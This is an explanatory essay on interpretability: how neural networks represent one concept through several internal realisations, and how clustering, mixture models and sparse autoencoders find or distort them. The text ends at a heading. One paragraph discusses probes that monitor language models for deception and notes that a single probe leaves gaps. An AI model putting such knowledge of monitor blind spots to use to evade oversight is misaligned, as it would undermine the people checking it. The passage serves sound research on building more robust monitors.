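# How neural networks represent one concept in several different internal ways

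## What it means for one concept to have several internal realisations

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its designers choose the training procedure, and training sets the weights that connect the layers. Nobody writes down how the finished network should recognise a dog or tell a true sentence from a false one. Interpretability is the study of how trained networks do such things. Its mechanistic branch examines a network's internal computations as well as its outputs.

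Much of this work tries to find where a network holds a given concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a *concept* as a reusable unit of information identifiable as the same thing across different contexts. "Grocery store", "Tuesday" and "this statement is true" are all concepts. The definition doesn't specify what form a concept takes inside the network, and one concept may take several. A *realisation* is one of the distinct internal states or pathways by which a network represents or computes a given concept. As a working rule, two candidates are separate realisations if each can represent or compute the concept when the other is absent.

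### Activations, directions, features

For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activation*, with one number for each neuron. A layer of 4,096 neurons produces 4,096 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space called activation space.

A *direction* is a vector in that space, or equivalently a weighted combination of neurons. Projecting an activation onto the direction gives a score. If the score is high when the concept is present and low otherwise, the direction reads the concept out. Adding a multiple of a direction to the activation can push the network's output towards the concept, but the best vector for pushing need not be the best one for reading. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it can be almost perpendicular, although the two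 must nearly coincide if both have lengths close to 1. Two different directions for one concept are therefore weak evidence of two realisations, because one may represent the concept and the other read it out within a single realisation.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations, in one or more dimensions. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour associated with the concept. The simplest feature is a single direction, but others need more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, tend to lie on a circle, and their representation does not divide into separate parts.

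*Superposition* means that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual model, in which the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each f is the strength of a feature and each w its direction. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in a space of m dimensions, so with more features than that, some directions overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up a little of the features it overlaps with. The scheme works because most features are absent from most inputs. In the extreme case of two features in one dimension, positive values can represent the first feature and negative values the second, as long as the two rarely occur together. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative outputs to zero can recover both almost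 perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary model that approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. An encoder assigns a strength to each dictionary entry, and a decoder adds up the entries weighted by their strengths. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, so most strengths end at zero. A dictionary entry and its strength together are called a *latent*. Latents are part of the autoencoder, not the network under study, and an autoencoder may split one feature into several latents, so counting latents does not give the number of realisations.

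### Many concepts in one unit

Several realisations of one concept are easy to confuse with the reverse case, *polysemanticity*, in which one unit responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a common element and did not find one. Images optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items. By contrast, a neuron from *Feature Visualization* (2017) responds to different kinds of balls. The images that excite it also vary a good deal, but they all fit a single concept.

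The neurons' outputs alone don't distinguish the cat-and-car neuron from the ball neuron. Both fire for visibly different pictures, and a person has to judge whether the pictures belong together. Olah and colleagues call any unit that responds to several cases "multifaceted", and treat polysemantic units as a special kind. Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, but Shi and colleagues point out that if a network's feature directions are perpendicular to each other but tilted away from the neuron axes, each neuron still responds to several features.

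A concept can involve many neurons and still have only one realisation. InceptionV1 has a fairly clean car neuron in one layer, and in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. If those neurons carry the feature jointly, so that later layers need the combination, the network has one distributed realisation of "car" at that layer. It would have several only if different subsets of the neurons could each carry the feature alone.

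### Inputs, regions and pathways

Three situations go by similar names in the literature, and they call for different evidence.

In the simplest case, different kinds of input activate the same unit. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied an image classifier with one output neuron for each of 1,000 classes. They found that the "grocery store" neuron responds to rows of produce, to a scene with a cashier, and to the storefront seen from the parking lot. The "movie theater" neuron responds to both rows of seats and a façade at night. Each of these kinds of input is called a *facet*. Finding several facets doesn't show how many routes lead from the input to the neuron, because in principle a crude detector could respond to all of them with one loose test.

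A concept can also have several realisations within a single layer, when inputs that share it produce activations in separate regions or when it can be read out along several directions. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes "bicycle" in a vision-language model by a set of directions, one for each of several vocabulary entries: the word itself, variants in capitalisation, inflections, aliases and translations. Describing the concept this way does not establish whether the model uses those directions separately. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) lists clouds of points, flat subspaces and curved surfaces as other shapes that a concept may take.

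Separate pathways compute the same concept across several layers. The clearest example is again in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues traced how the network detects dog heads. Over three layers, one pathway detects heads that face left and a mirrored pathway detects heads that face right. Each inhibits the other at every step, and both then feed neurons that respond to a head in either orientation. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". It somewhat surprised them, since the network could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout regardless of position. Left-facing and right-facing heads would then have been two facets with a single realisation. Pathways can also duplicate each other's work on the same input, so that one serves as a backup. Circuit researchers describe these with OR gates.

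Dog heads are an example of all three situations at once, with two kinds of photograph, two groups of active neurons in the intermediate layers, and two chains of connections. Finding two clusters of photographs establishes only the first situation.

### AND, OR, and an OR of ANDs

Two words from logic are enough to write such structures down. An AND is true when all of its parts are true. An OR is true when at least one of its parts is true, and it remains true when several are. (The left and right dog-head pathways depart from this a little, because they suppress each other. Olah and colleagues remark that the circuit has some of the character of an exclusive or, which is false when both parts are true.)

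Suppose that a network labels a photograph "grocery store" if it shows rows of produce, or if it shows a storefront with a sign. The sign is an addition to the real example, to give one of the alternatives two parts. Write P for produce, F for a storefront and S for a sign. The rule is then

grocery store = P OR (F AND S).

The rule P OR (F AND S) is an OR of ANDs. Each term of the OR is one sufficient way to reach the concept, and each AND lists what that way requires. P counts as an AND with one member. The rule has other equivalent forms, such as (P OR F) AND (P OR S), but the OR of ANDs is more useful here because it shows each alternative as a separate term.

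A single artificial neuron can follow the rule. Give produce a weight of 2, the storefront and the sign a weight of 1 each, and let the neuron fire when the sum reaches 2:

| Produce (P) | Storefront (F) | Sign (S) | 2P + F + S | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | yes |
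| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | yes |

A second network could produce the same table with one neuron that detects signed storefronts, another that detects produce, and a third that fires when either of them does. The two networks behave identically, but only the second has a separate internal state for "storefront with a sign", which an analyst could find and switch off. A formula that fits a network's behaviour is therefore a hypothesis about its internal realisations, and checking it requires looking inside the network.

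### What goes wrong with only one realisation

Under this formula, a detector built on P misses every signed storefront, and an edit that deletes P leaves the other term intact, so the network still recognises grocery stores. Switching the concept on is much easier because activating any one term is enough. Inducing a behaviour with one direction therefore gives little evidence about whether other realisations exist. Barez and colleagues make a related point about refusal, a chatbot's tendency to decline harmful requests. Researchers have found a single direction that steers models towards or away from refusing, but this does not show that the direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

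In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a property from activations, on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. When applied to negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the probes between layers 4 and 10 reversed true and false, scoring near 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Probes in the middle layers worked on the negated statements too.

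When a probe fails to transfer, it may mean that the concept has another realisation, or that the probe never found the concept. Here, the first explanation would give truth two realisations, one for plain statements and one for negated ones. The paper favours the second explanation, that the early probes had picked up the form of the sentence and the model had not yet computed truth. It measures how much of the truth-related variation lies along a direction that flips its meaning when "not" appears, and how much lies along a direction that does not. The flipping direction accounts for more at layer 7 (about 0.38 against 0.1), the two are level at layer 12, and the stable direction accounts for more by the middle of the network.

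A single direction sometimes generalises to very different statements. Barez and colleagues count the success of linear probes across many concepts as evidence for simple linear features, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* assumes such features. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines published truth probes for models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons reached an accuracy of 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translation, where a classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.49. Probes trained on "larger than" alone and tested on "smaller than" reached 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.55 for the larger. How well a probe generalises seems to depend heavily on the variety of its training examples.

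This matters most for monitors that watch a model for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports baseline scores from 0.374 on one dataset to 0.984 on another, on the same scale as the truth probes' scores, and suggests that several specialised probes may be more robust than one general detector. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) also favours several probes, but some of the failures it describes came from training data with too little variety in writing style. Once the data included four style variations, probes worked on styles they had not seen before. "Deception" may also be one name for several concepts. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Natarajan and colleagues found that types of deception can have different representations in one model, although some of them overlap heavily. A single probe leaves gaps whether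 deception is one concept or several, so the distinction matters less to whoever runs the monitor than to an analyst deciding which representations count as realisations of the same concept.

Appapogu and colleagues offer two terms for judging such a list. A representation is *complete* if it covers the whole concept and *exclusive* if it covers nothing else. To test a candidate representation of "animals", they draw points from it, shift a language model's activations towards each point and check what the model writes. If the text mentions only mammals, the candidate may be exclusive but it is incomplete. Across six concepts and four models, flat subspaces with an offset from the origin covered more of a concept than single directions. Much of the gain came from the better offset rather than the choice of directions within the subspace, so a richer description can score higher without revealing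 any additional realisation.

These difficulties suggest an order of work. The analyst first collects candidate realisations, both groups of activations and pathways, and sets aside those that the tools produced. The analyst then writes down the rest in a form specific enough to be proved wrong, for which the AND/OR graph is the main format. The third step is to check whether the concept splits into parts at all, because clustering methods return parts even when it doesn't. Last, the analyst tests the list against the network, looking for realisations it omits and for different lists that fit equally well.

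## Finding the separate groups of activations behind one concept

If a network represents a concept in several separate regions of a layer's activation space, an analyst can look for those regions by clustering. The analyst records the layer's activation for each of a set of inputs that contain the concept, then uses an algorithm to group activations that lie close together. Each group may be one of the network's representations of the concept, but some groups may instead reflect the topic or wording of the inputs.

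### A concept in two places

A made-up layer with two neurons shows why the groups matter. When the concept is absent, activations centre on (0, 0). When it is present, 70% of activations centre on (3, 0) and 30% on (0, 3). Each coordinate also has noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The *difference-in-means* direction is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The average with the concept is 0.7 × (3, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 3) = (2.1, 0.9) and the average without it is (0, 0), so the direction is (2.1, 0.9). A simple detector projects each activation onto this direction, scaled to length 1, and reports the concept when the score passes 1.14, the midpoint between the two averages. The centre of the common group scores 2.76, but the centre of the rarer group scores only 1.18. The detector finds about 82% of cases overall but misses about 48% of the rarer group, because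 noise pushes them below the threshold.

An OR of two detectors does much better. One fires when the first coordinate exceeds 1.5, and the other when the second coordinate does.

| Detector | Misses, common group | Misses, rarer group | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, 70/30 examples | 5.3% | 48.4% | 12.7% |
| Difference in means, 50/50 examples | 14.4% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
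| OR of two detectors | 6.2% | 6.2% | 12.9% |

Much of the error comes from the unequal group sizes. With equal numbers of examples from both groups, the direction points midway between them and misses 14% of each. But an analyst who doesn't know about the groups can't balance them. Lowering the threshold instead would produce false positives on about 64% of the inputs that lack the concept by the time the original direction's misses on the rarer group fell to 6%.

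The example is also an easy case for the difference in means, because both groups lie on the same side of the origin. If two equal-sized groups were at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), their averages would cancel and the difference in means would be zero.

### From examples to clusters

The procedure begins with examples of the concept in varied settings, because clustering can't find a realisation that doesn't occur in any of the examples. A realisation that occurs in 2% of cases has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in a random sample of 20. It therefore helps to seek out unusual cases, such as negated sentences, or drawings instead of photographs.

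Next, the analyst runs the network on every example and records the activation at each layer. A language model produces one activation per token (a word or part of a word), and InceptionV1 produces one per patch of the picture, so the analyst has to choose a position as well as a layer. Appapogu and colleagues, for instance, record the activation just before the word that names an instance of the concept.

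Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and most of the variation in them has nothing to do with the concept. If the layer in the example had 4,096 neurons, all with the same amount of noise, two activations would lie about 90.5 apart on average if they came from the same group and about 90.6 apart if they came from different groups. The distance would vary by about 1 from pair to pair, so individual distances would barely distinguish the groups. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most and drops the rest. In the example, the variance is 4.8 along the line between the two centres and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so PCA keeps that line if it has enough examples. But PCA uses no information about the concept, and if the activations vary more with topic than between the groups, it keeps the topic directions first.

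Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, plot activations in two dimensions so that similar ones land near each other. These plots are useful for visual inspection, but they can hide groups. In *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a linear probe on a language model's activations classified instructions by task type with over 98% accuracy. The paper suggests that the task types may be separated along dimensions that its low-dimensional plot missed.

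After this reduction, the analyst clusters the points, usually with *k-means*. This algorithm starts with k trial centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. In the two-neuron example, a boundary halfway between the two true centres would put about 2% of the points on the wrong side. The analyst then looks at inputs from near the centre and at the edges of each cluster and writes down what they have in common.

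The last step is to check the clusters against control inputs, which lack the concept but otherwise resemble the examples. The analyst projects these inputs in the same way and assigns them to the existing clusters. If they fall into a cluster as readily as the examples did, that cluster represents something other than the concept.

### The images behind one neuron

Nguyen and colleagues developed an early version of this procedure to find the facets of a neuron. Researchers could already generate a picture of what a neuron responds to by starting from a random image and adjusting its pixels, step by step, to raise the neuron's activation, with penalties to keep the result looking natural. However, different random starts usually led to the same picture, and the pictures tended to mix fragments of several kinds of object. Nguyen and colleagues instead used clustering to choose the starting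 images, and called the method *multifaceted feature visualisation*.

For the "bell pepper" neuron, "Multifaceted Feature Visualization" took all of the roughly 1,300 training images of bell peppers and recorded the 4,096 activations that each produced in the layer just before the output. It reduced these to 50 dimensions with PCA, then to two with t-SNE, and used k-means to group the images into 10 clusters. For each cluster, it averaged the 15 images nearest the centre, pixel by pixel, and used the blurred result as the starting point for optimising an image to activate the neuron. The resulting pictures included a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant.

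The optimisation also served as a partial check on the clusters. One cluster held stuffed peppers, but the picture produced from it did not properly show one, perhaps because the neuron gives little weight to the stuffing. A group can therefore exist in a layer without mattering much to the neuron that takes input from it. Other clusters overlapped with different concepts. Some of the pictures produced for "grocery store" showed rows of fruit, and the network labelled them "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than "grocery store".

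Hidden neurons have no class label, so Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 images that activated each neuron most. One neuron responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. It may detect "something underwater", or the clusters may have mixed different kinds of images, in which case using more clusters might have separated the four. Two techniques for tracing a neuron's response back to parts of the image did not show which explanation was correct.

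Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied whole layers of InceptionV1 rather than single neurons. They ran a million images through the network, kept the activation from one random patch of each image, and used UMAP to arrange the activations on a plane. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture for each average. In one layer's map, or *activation atlas*, animal heads fill one corner and gradually give way to fur, then legs, then bare ground.

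A grid doesn't follow any natural gaps between groups. Carter and colleagues tried k-means and two other clustering algorithms instead, but judged the pictures harder to interpret. The map also changes with the grid size and the projection settings. An atlas is therefore better for spotting candidate groups than for counting them.

To narrow the map to one concept, Carter and colleagues kept only the activations that push the output towards it. The result depends on the filter. Activations for fish raise the score for "snorkel", but a filter that keeps only activations that raise "snorkel" more than any other label may drop them. A map comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" contained a region that resembled the red stitching of a baseball, and when the researchers pasted a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, the label changed to "great white shark". Ten such patches, each pasted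 onto 1,000 images, changed the label as intended in about two images out of five. These tests are better evidence than the map alone because they link a region to the network's behaviour.

### Neurons on and off

The methods so far compare activations by their exact values. *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, Kwon and Choi, 2024) records only whether each neuron is on (its output is above zero) or off. It calls the resulting string of ones and zeros a *configuration*, and measures the distance between two inputs by counting the neurons whose states differ (the Hamming distance). This choice has a mathematical basis, because in networks of the kind it studies, all inputs that share a complete configuration from a given layer onwards pass through the same linear function on their way to the output.

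The method starts from a single input and groups it with its nearest neighbours by configuration to form a positive set of five to ten inputs. The rest of the training data forms a negative set. Among the neurons whose state is the same for every positive input, the algorithm picks the nine to fifteen whose frequency of being on differs most between the two sets. For example, if two neurons are on for all the positive inputs, one that is on for 5% of the negative inputs would rank ahead of one that is on for 60% of them. Every input that matches all the chosen states belongs to the *relaxed decision region*, which is "relaxed" because the other neurons can be in any state. With fewer chosen neurons, the region captures a more general concept.

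Each region is an AND of neuron states, so several regions for one concept would make an OR of ANDs, the form used earlier for "grocery store". However, the method doesn't find the set of regions that make up the OR. It gathers inputs that share the starting input's configuration, and what they have in common may not be the concept the analyst had in mind. From one picture labelled "oboe", it collected images from the classes "oboe", "stage" and "cocktail shaker" that all show a person with a stick. To list the different ways a network represents a chosen concept, an analyst would have to repeat the search from many examples and merge the regions that overlap.

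Chang and colleagues tested the method on networks trained only to tell cats from dogs, and checked whether the regions grouped animals of the same breed. In three networks, 35% to 41% of the images in a region shared the starting animal's breed. Simply taking the nearest neighbours by on/off configuration gave 30% to 33%, and by ordinary distance 17% to 28%. Comparing on/off states therefore grouped breeds better than ordinary distance did, but most of each region still consisted of other breeds. Because the networks weren't trained to distinguish breeds, it is hard to tell how much of this mixing comes from the method.

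### Regions with a shape

K-means describes a cluster by its centre alone. A *mixture of factor analysers* (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s, also describes the directions in which each cluster spreads. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to language models. For an activation x in region k, the model is

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, and the columns of Wₖ are a few directions in which the region is elongated. The vector z gives the position of x along those directions, and ε is independent noise in each neuron. Each region is a Gaussian cloud with covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. The columns of Wₖ are not meaningful individually, because multiplying Wₖ on the right by any rotation matrix gives the same cloud.

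Training adjusts all the regions together so as to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. An activation can belong partly to several regions. The *responsibility* of region k for x is

Rₖ(x) = πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼN(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ),

where πₖ is the weight of region k in the mixture and N is the Gaussian density. In the two-neuron example, take an input that contains the concept and produces the activation (1, 2). Its squared distance is 8 from (3, 0) and 2 from (0, 3). The terms for the two groups are proportional to 0.7 × e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.013 and 0.3 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.110, so the rarer group has a responsibility of about 0.90.

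Shafran and colleagues trained twelve such models on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten directions per region. They used K-means to set the starting centres and trained on 100 million activations from general text, so each model maps a whole layer and the analyst looks up the concept afterwards. Concepts often covered several neighbouring regions. "Emotions", for example, included separate regions for happiness and surprise. A language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours and judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. Whether such neighbours count as separate realisations depends on the concept. Happiness and surprise can each represent "emotion" without the other, but an analyst studying happiness would count only the happiness region.

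One experiment helps show whether a concept lies in which region an activation falls in or in its position within that region. The task was to find the part of an activation that encodes a given variable and change the model's answer by altering only that part. In Gemma, the region centres alone scored 86% for the continent a place belongs to, as well as the full model did. For a variable that points to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, removing the within-region directions cut the score from 80% to 39%, so a list of clusters alone would have missed much of this variable.

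On the continent task, a single factor analyser, with one region for everything, matched the mixture, so the result doesn't show that the model needs separate regions for continents. The continent can evidently be described either as a choice among clusters or as a position in one flat subspace. The separate regions helped on the multiple-choice task, where the single analyser reached only 35%.

Moving activations towards a region's centre also steered the models' text towards the region's theme, in most settings more effectively than adding a direction from a sparse autoencoder. In the MAxBench comparison by Appapogu and colleagues, MFA also scored above sparse autoencoders in the small model Gemma-3-1B, but below flat subspaces with an offset. They used only one region per concept, which puts MFA at a disadvantage if concepts spread over several regions. Another weakness is that MFA assigns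 every activation to a region, even an activation unlike anything in its training data. A large error when MFA reconstructs the activation from that region is a sign of this problem.

### Which layer, and how many clusters

The groups an analyst finds depend heavily on the layer. Nguyen and colleagues saw no noticeable facets in the first two layers of their network. From the third layer on, a neuron's facets differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, and closer to the output they showed different kinds of object. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, Carter and colleagues found separate regions for sand and water, both of which push the output towards "sandbar", but the two had merged in a later layer. An analyst who clustered patches from sandbar pictures at the middle layer alone might list sand and water as two realisations of the concept, though they are more plausibly two parts of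 one realisation, joined by an AND.

The opposite mistake is likely near the output, where separate representations may already have merged, as those of left-facing and right-facing dog heads do in InceptionV1. Shafran and colleagues sampled layers at about one third and two thirds of each model's depth. Appapogu and colleagues used one middle-to-late layer per model, partly because sparse autoencoders were already available for it. Someone studying a single concept usually has enough compute to cluster every layer. Positions in activation space don't carry over from one layer to the next, so layers have to be compared by which inputs they group together. If the same pictures stay together over several layers, their grouping is less likely to be an accident of one projection.

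Choosing the number of clusters, k, is harder. Nguyen and colleagues set it by hand and left open how many facets there truly are. A common aid is the *silhouette score*. If a point's average distance is a to the other members of its cluster and b to the members of the nearest other cluster, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. The score approaches 1 for points in tight, well-separated clusters and falls to about 0 for points on the boundary between two clusters.

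*Finding Visual Task Vectors* (2024) uses the silhouette score and the similar Davies–Bouldin score to check which of a network's activations cluster by task, using known task labels. Without labels, the analyst can run k-means with different numbers of clusters, k, and choose the k with the highest average silhouette. But the silhouette score is undefined at k = 1, so it can't show that a concept has only one realisation. K-means will also split a continuous feature that has no separate groups.

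Using more clusters gives finer groups, but these do not necessarily correspond better to anything in the network. When Shafran and colleagues increased the number of regions, more of the regions were narrow, but steering with their centres did not consistently improve. A sensible precaution is to repeat the clustering with different starting centres and different random subsets of the examples, and keep only the groups that recur.

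### Clusters that follow topic or wording

Even a stable cluster may have little to do with the concept. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) examines how language models' activations differ between correct and incorrect answers. The activations form a distinct cluster for each task, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers is secondary. Clustering the activations from correct answers alone would therefore probably group them by task.

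Wording can dominate the groups in the same way, but how strongly depends on the model, even when the procedure is the same. Shafran and colleagues found that regions in Gemma-2-2B tend to follow particular tokens, such as the word "in" across varying contexts, and that this tendency strengthens as the number of regions grows. Regions in Llama-3.1-8B mostly follow themes, even when there are 32,000.

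Matched controls help separate these effects from the concept. For each cluster, the analyst collects inputs with the same topic and wording but without the concept, and subtracts their average activation from the cluster's average. The difference estimates what the concept itself adds. In the two-neuron example, the controls for both groups centre on (0, 0), so the concept adds (3, 0) in one group and (0, 3) in the other. These directions are perpendicular, as expected of two realisations. If the second group instead came from a different topic, whose controls centre on (−3, 3), the concept would add (3, 0) in both groups. Clustering would still find two groups, but a single direction would account for the concept in both.

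Which negative examples count as matched depends on the question. Chang and colleagues wanted to know why a network labelled a picture of a French bulldog as a Saluki, so they used other French bulldogs as the negative set. The resulting region pointed to the dog's long legs. With random images instead, the method might have picked out neurons that respond to dogs in general.

*The Geometries of Truth* provides some evidence that neural networks represent truth separately for each task. Probes trained on different tasks had nearly perpendicular directions, and no combination of the other tasks' directions worked as well as a task's own probe. But these directions were probe weights, which can be a poor guide to how two classes of activations differ. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares probe weights with the difference between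 the class means for 150 probes in two language models. The median similarity was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The weights also changed with the questions used for training, while the difference in means was stable. The case for separate representations of truth would be considerably stronger if the differences in means were also nearly perpendicular across tasks.

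## Telling a model's own realisations from artefacts of a sparse autoencoder

Many analysts train a sparse autoencoder instead of clustering activations, and look for latents that fire on inputs containing the concept. Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few latents at a time, which can produce several latents from a single direction in the network, each with its own triggers. Finding several latents for a concept therefore doesn't by itself show that the network has several realisations of it.

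### The training loss

For an activation x, a standard sparse autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the strengths in f are never negative. Each column of W_d is the vector of one latent, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimises the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

over millions of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, also fix the length of every column at 1. Without some such rule, training could halve all the strengths and double all the vectors, which would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Another common design, TopK, has no penalty term and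 keeps only the k largest strengths for each input.

Only the reconstruction error ties the latents to the network. The sparsity penalty is included because sparse latents tend to be easier to interpret. Both designs enforce sparsity separately for each input, so nothing requires the same latent to represent a concept across inputs. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) regard this as the root cause of the problems below.

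### How a specific latent hides a general one

Suppose a network represents "animal" with a direction p and adds a second direction c when the animal is a dog. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A cat produces the activation p and a dog produces p + c. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both activations perfectly:

| Input | Dictionary A: p and c | Dictionary B: p and (p + c)/√2 |
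|---|---|---|
| Cat, p | p at 1 (total 1) | p at 1 (total 1) |
| Dog, p + c | p at 1, c at 1 (total 2) | (p + c)/√2 at 1.41 (total 1.41) |

Neither dictionary makes any error, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower for B. If 20% of inputs contain a cat and 5% a dog, the average penalty is 0.30λ for A and about 0.27λ for B. TopK also favours B, because B needs only one active latent for a dog, which leaves room for another latent. But A has the network's own directions, and the "animal" latent in B is inactive on every dog. This is *absorption*, in which a general latent is inactive wherever a more specific latent can supply its part of the reconstruction.

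Training can get from A to B in small steps by tilting the dog latent's vector towards p, so that it is proportional to c + δp, with δ rising from 0 to 1. On a dog, the strength of the animal latent falls to 1 − δ and that of the dog latent rises to √(1 + δ²). Their total falls continuously, from 2 at the start to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at the end. Shi and colleagues present a similar construction and point out that it compares dictionaries from only one family, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Under TopK, the intermediate steps don't reduce the number of active latents, because both stay active until δ reaches 1.

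An analyst who saw only dictionary B would describe "animal" as an OR of two latents. This description is correct for the dictionary, since an animal is present exactly when one of the two fires. But the network uses p in both cases, so it has a single realisation of the concept.

### Splitting, hedging and composition

In *splitting*, several narrower latents that rarely fire together replace a broad one. A larger dictionary might have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. Together, the narrow latents are again in effect an OR.

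The loss favours splitting because a narrow latent can fit its own inputs more closely without increasing the number of active latents. Suppose commas produce the activation (1, 0.3) and full stops (1, −0.3). A single punctuation latent along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.09 on each. Separate latents for commas and full stops leave no error and raise the total strength per input only from 1 to 1.04. Keeping the punctuation latent and adding others for the second coordinate would also remove the error, but would raise the total to 1.3.

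In this example, the narrow latents at least follow a real difference between commas and full stops. Makelov and colleagues showed that splitting can lower the loss even without such a difference. As Shi and colleagues describe the test, the data came from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features was two. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents for every penalty weight up to about 7. This holds with unlimited data, so collecting more activations would not solve the problem.

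*Hedging* is the opposite error. When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, one latent may merge features that tend to occur together. The reconstruction error causes this, not the sparsity penalty. If a single latent had to represent the cat-and-dog data, the vector with the smallest error would point along p + 0.24c, a mixture that matches neither p nor c. Hedging can hide a true second realisation by merging it with the first. Makelov and colleagues found a related problem, *occlusion*, in which an autoencoder learned only the larger of two task-relevant attributes, even when it was only slightly larger. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the corresponding state.

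A merged latent may not be a mistake. Shi and colleagues point out that networks sometimes merge correlated features themselves, in which case the merged latent describes the network correctly.

Sparsity also encourages latents for combinations, such as "red triangle", in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder, whose latents they called *meta-latents*, on the decoder vectors of the first. With 2,304 meta-latents, about four of them active for each decoder vector, it explained 55.47% of the variance in the 49,152 decoder vectors of a dictionary for the language model GPT-2. In the example above, this method could reveal the combination in dictionary B, whose dog vector is an equal mixture of p and c. But it examines only the autoencoder's weights, so it doesn't test whether the network uses the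 meta-latents either.

### Ten latents for two word orders

A well-documented case of splitting comes from GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that occurs only once. That name can come first or second in the opening clause, and earlier research found that the model uses this position, a binary attribute, to determine which name to ignore.

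Makelov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations for such sentences. They report that the autoencoders tended to use many more than two latents for binary attributes, and that most of these latents had no clear interpretation. According to Shi and colleagues, the position attribute was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common, and the sets hardly overlapped.

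These ten latents are unlikely to be ten separate realisations of "the name comes first". Makelov and colleagues also built dictionaries from the known attributes of each sentence, with one vector for each value of an attribute, so position needed only two. These supervised dictionaries approximated the activations well and gave better control over the model's answers than the autoencoders did, so the two position vectors served the model's computation at least as well as the ten latents. Some of the ten may still have distinct effects, but Shi and colleagues found no study that had tested this.

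Although opaque triggers are a warning sign, clear triggers don't prove that latents are the model's own realisations. In an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, also in the survey, people looked at the sets of sentences that scored highest along given directions in the language model BERT. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single coordinates, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of random groups of sentences. Ten latents with clear labels could therefore still be pieces of one direction.

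### Measuring absorption

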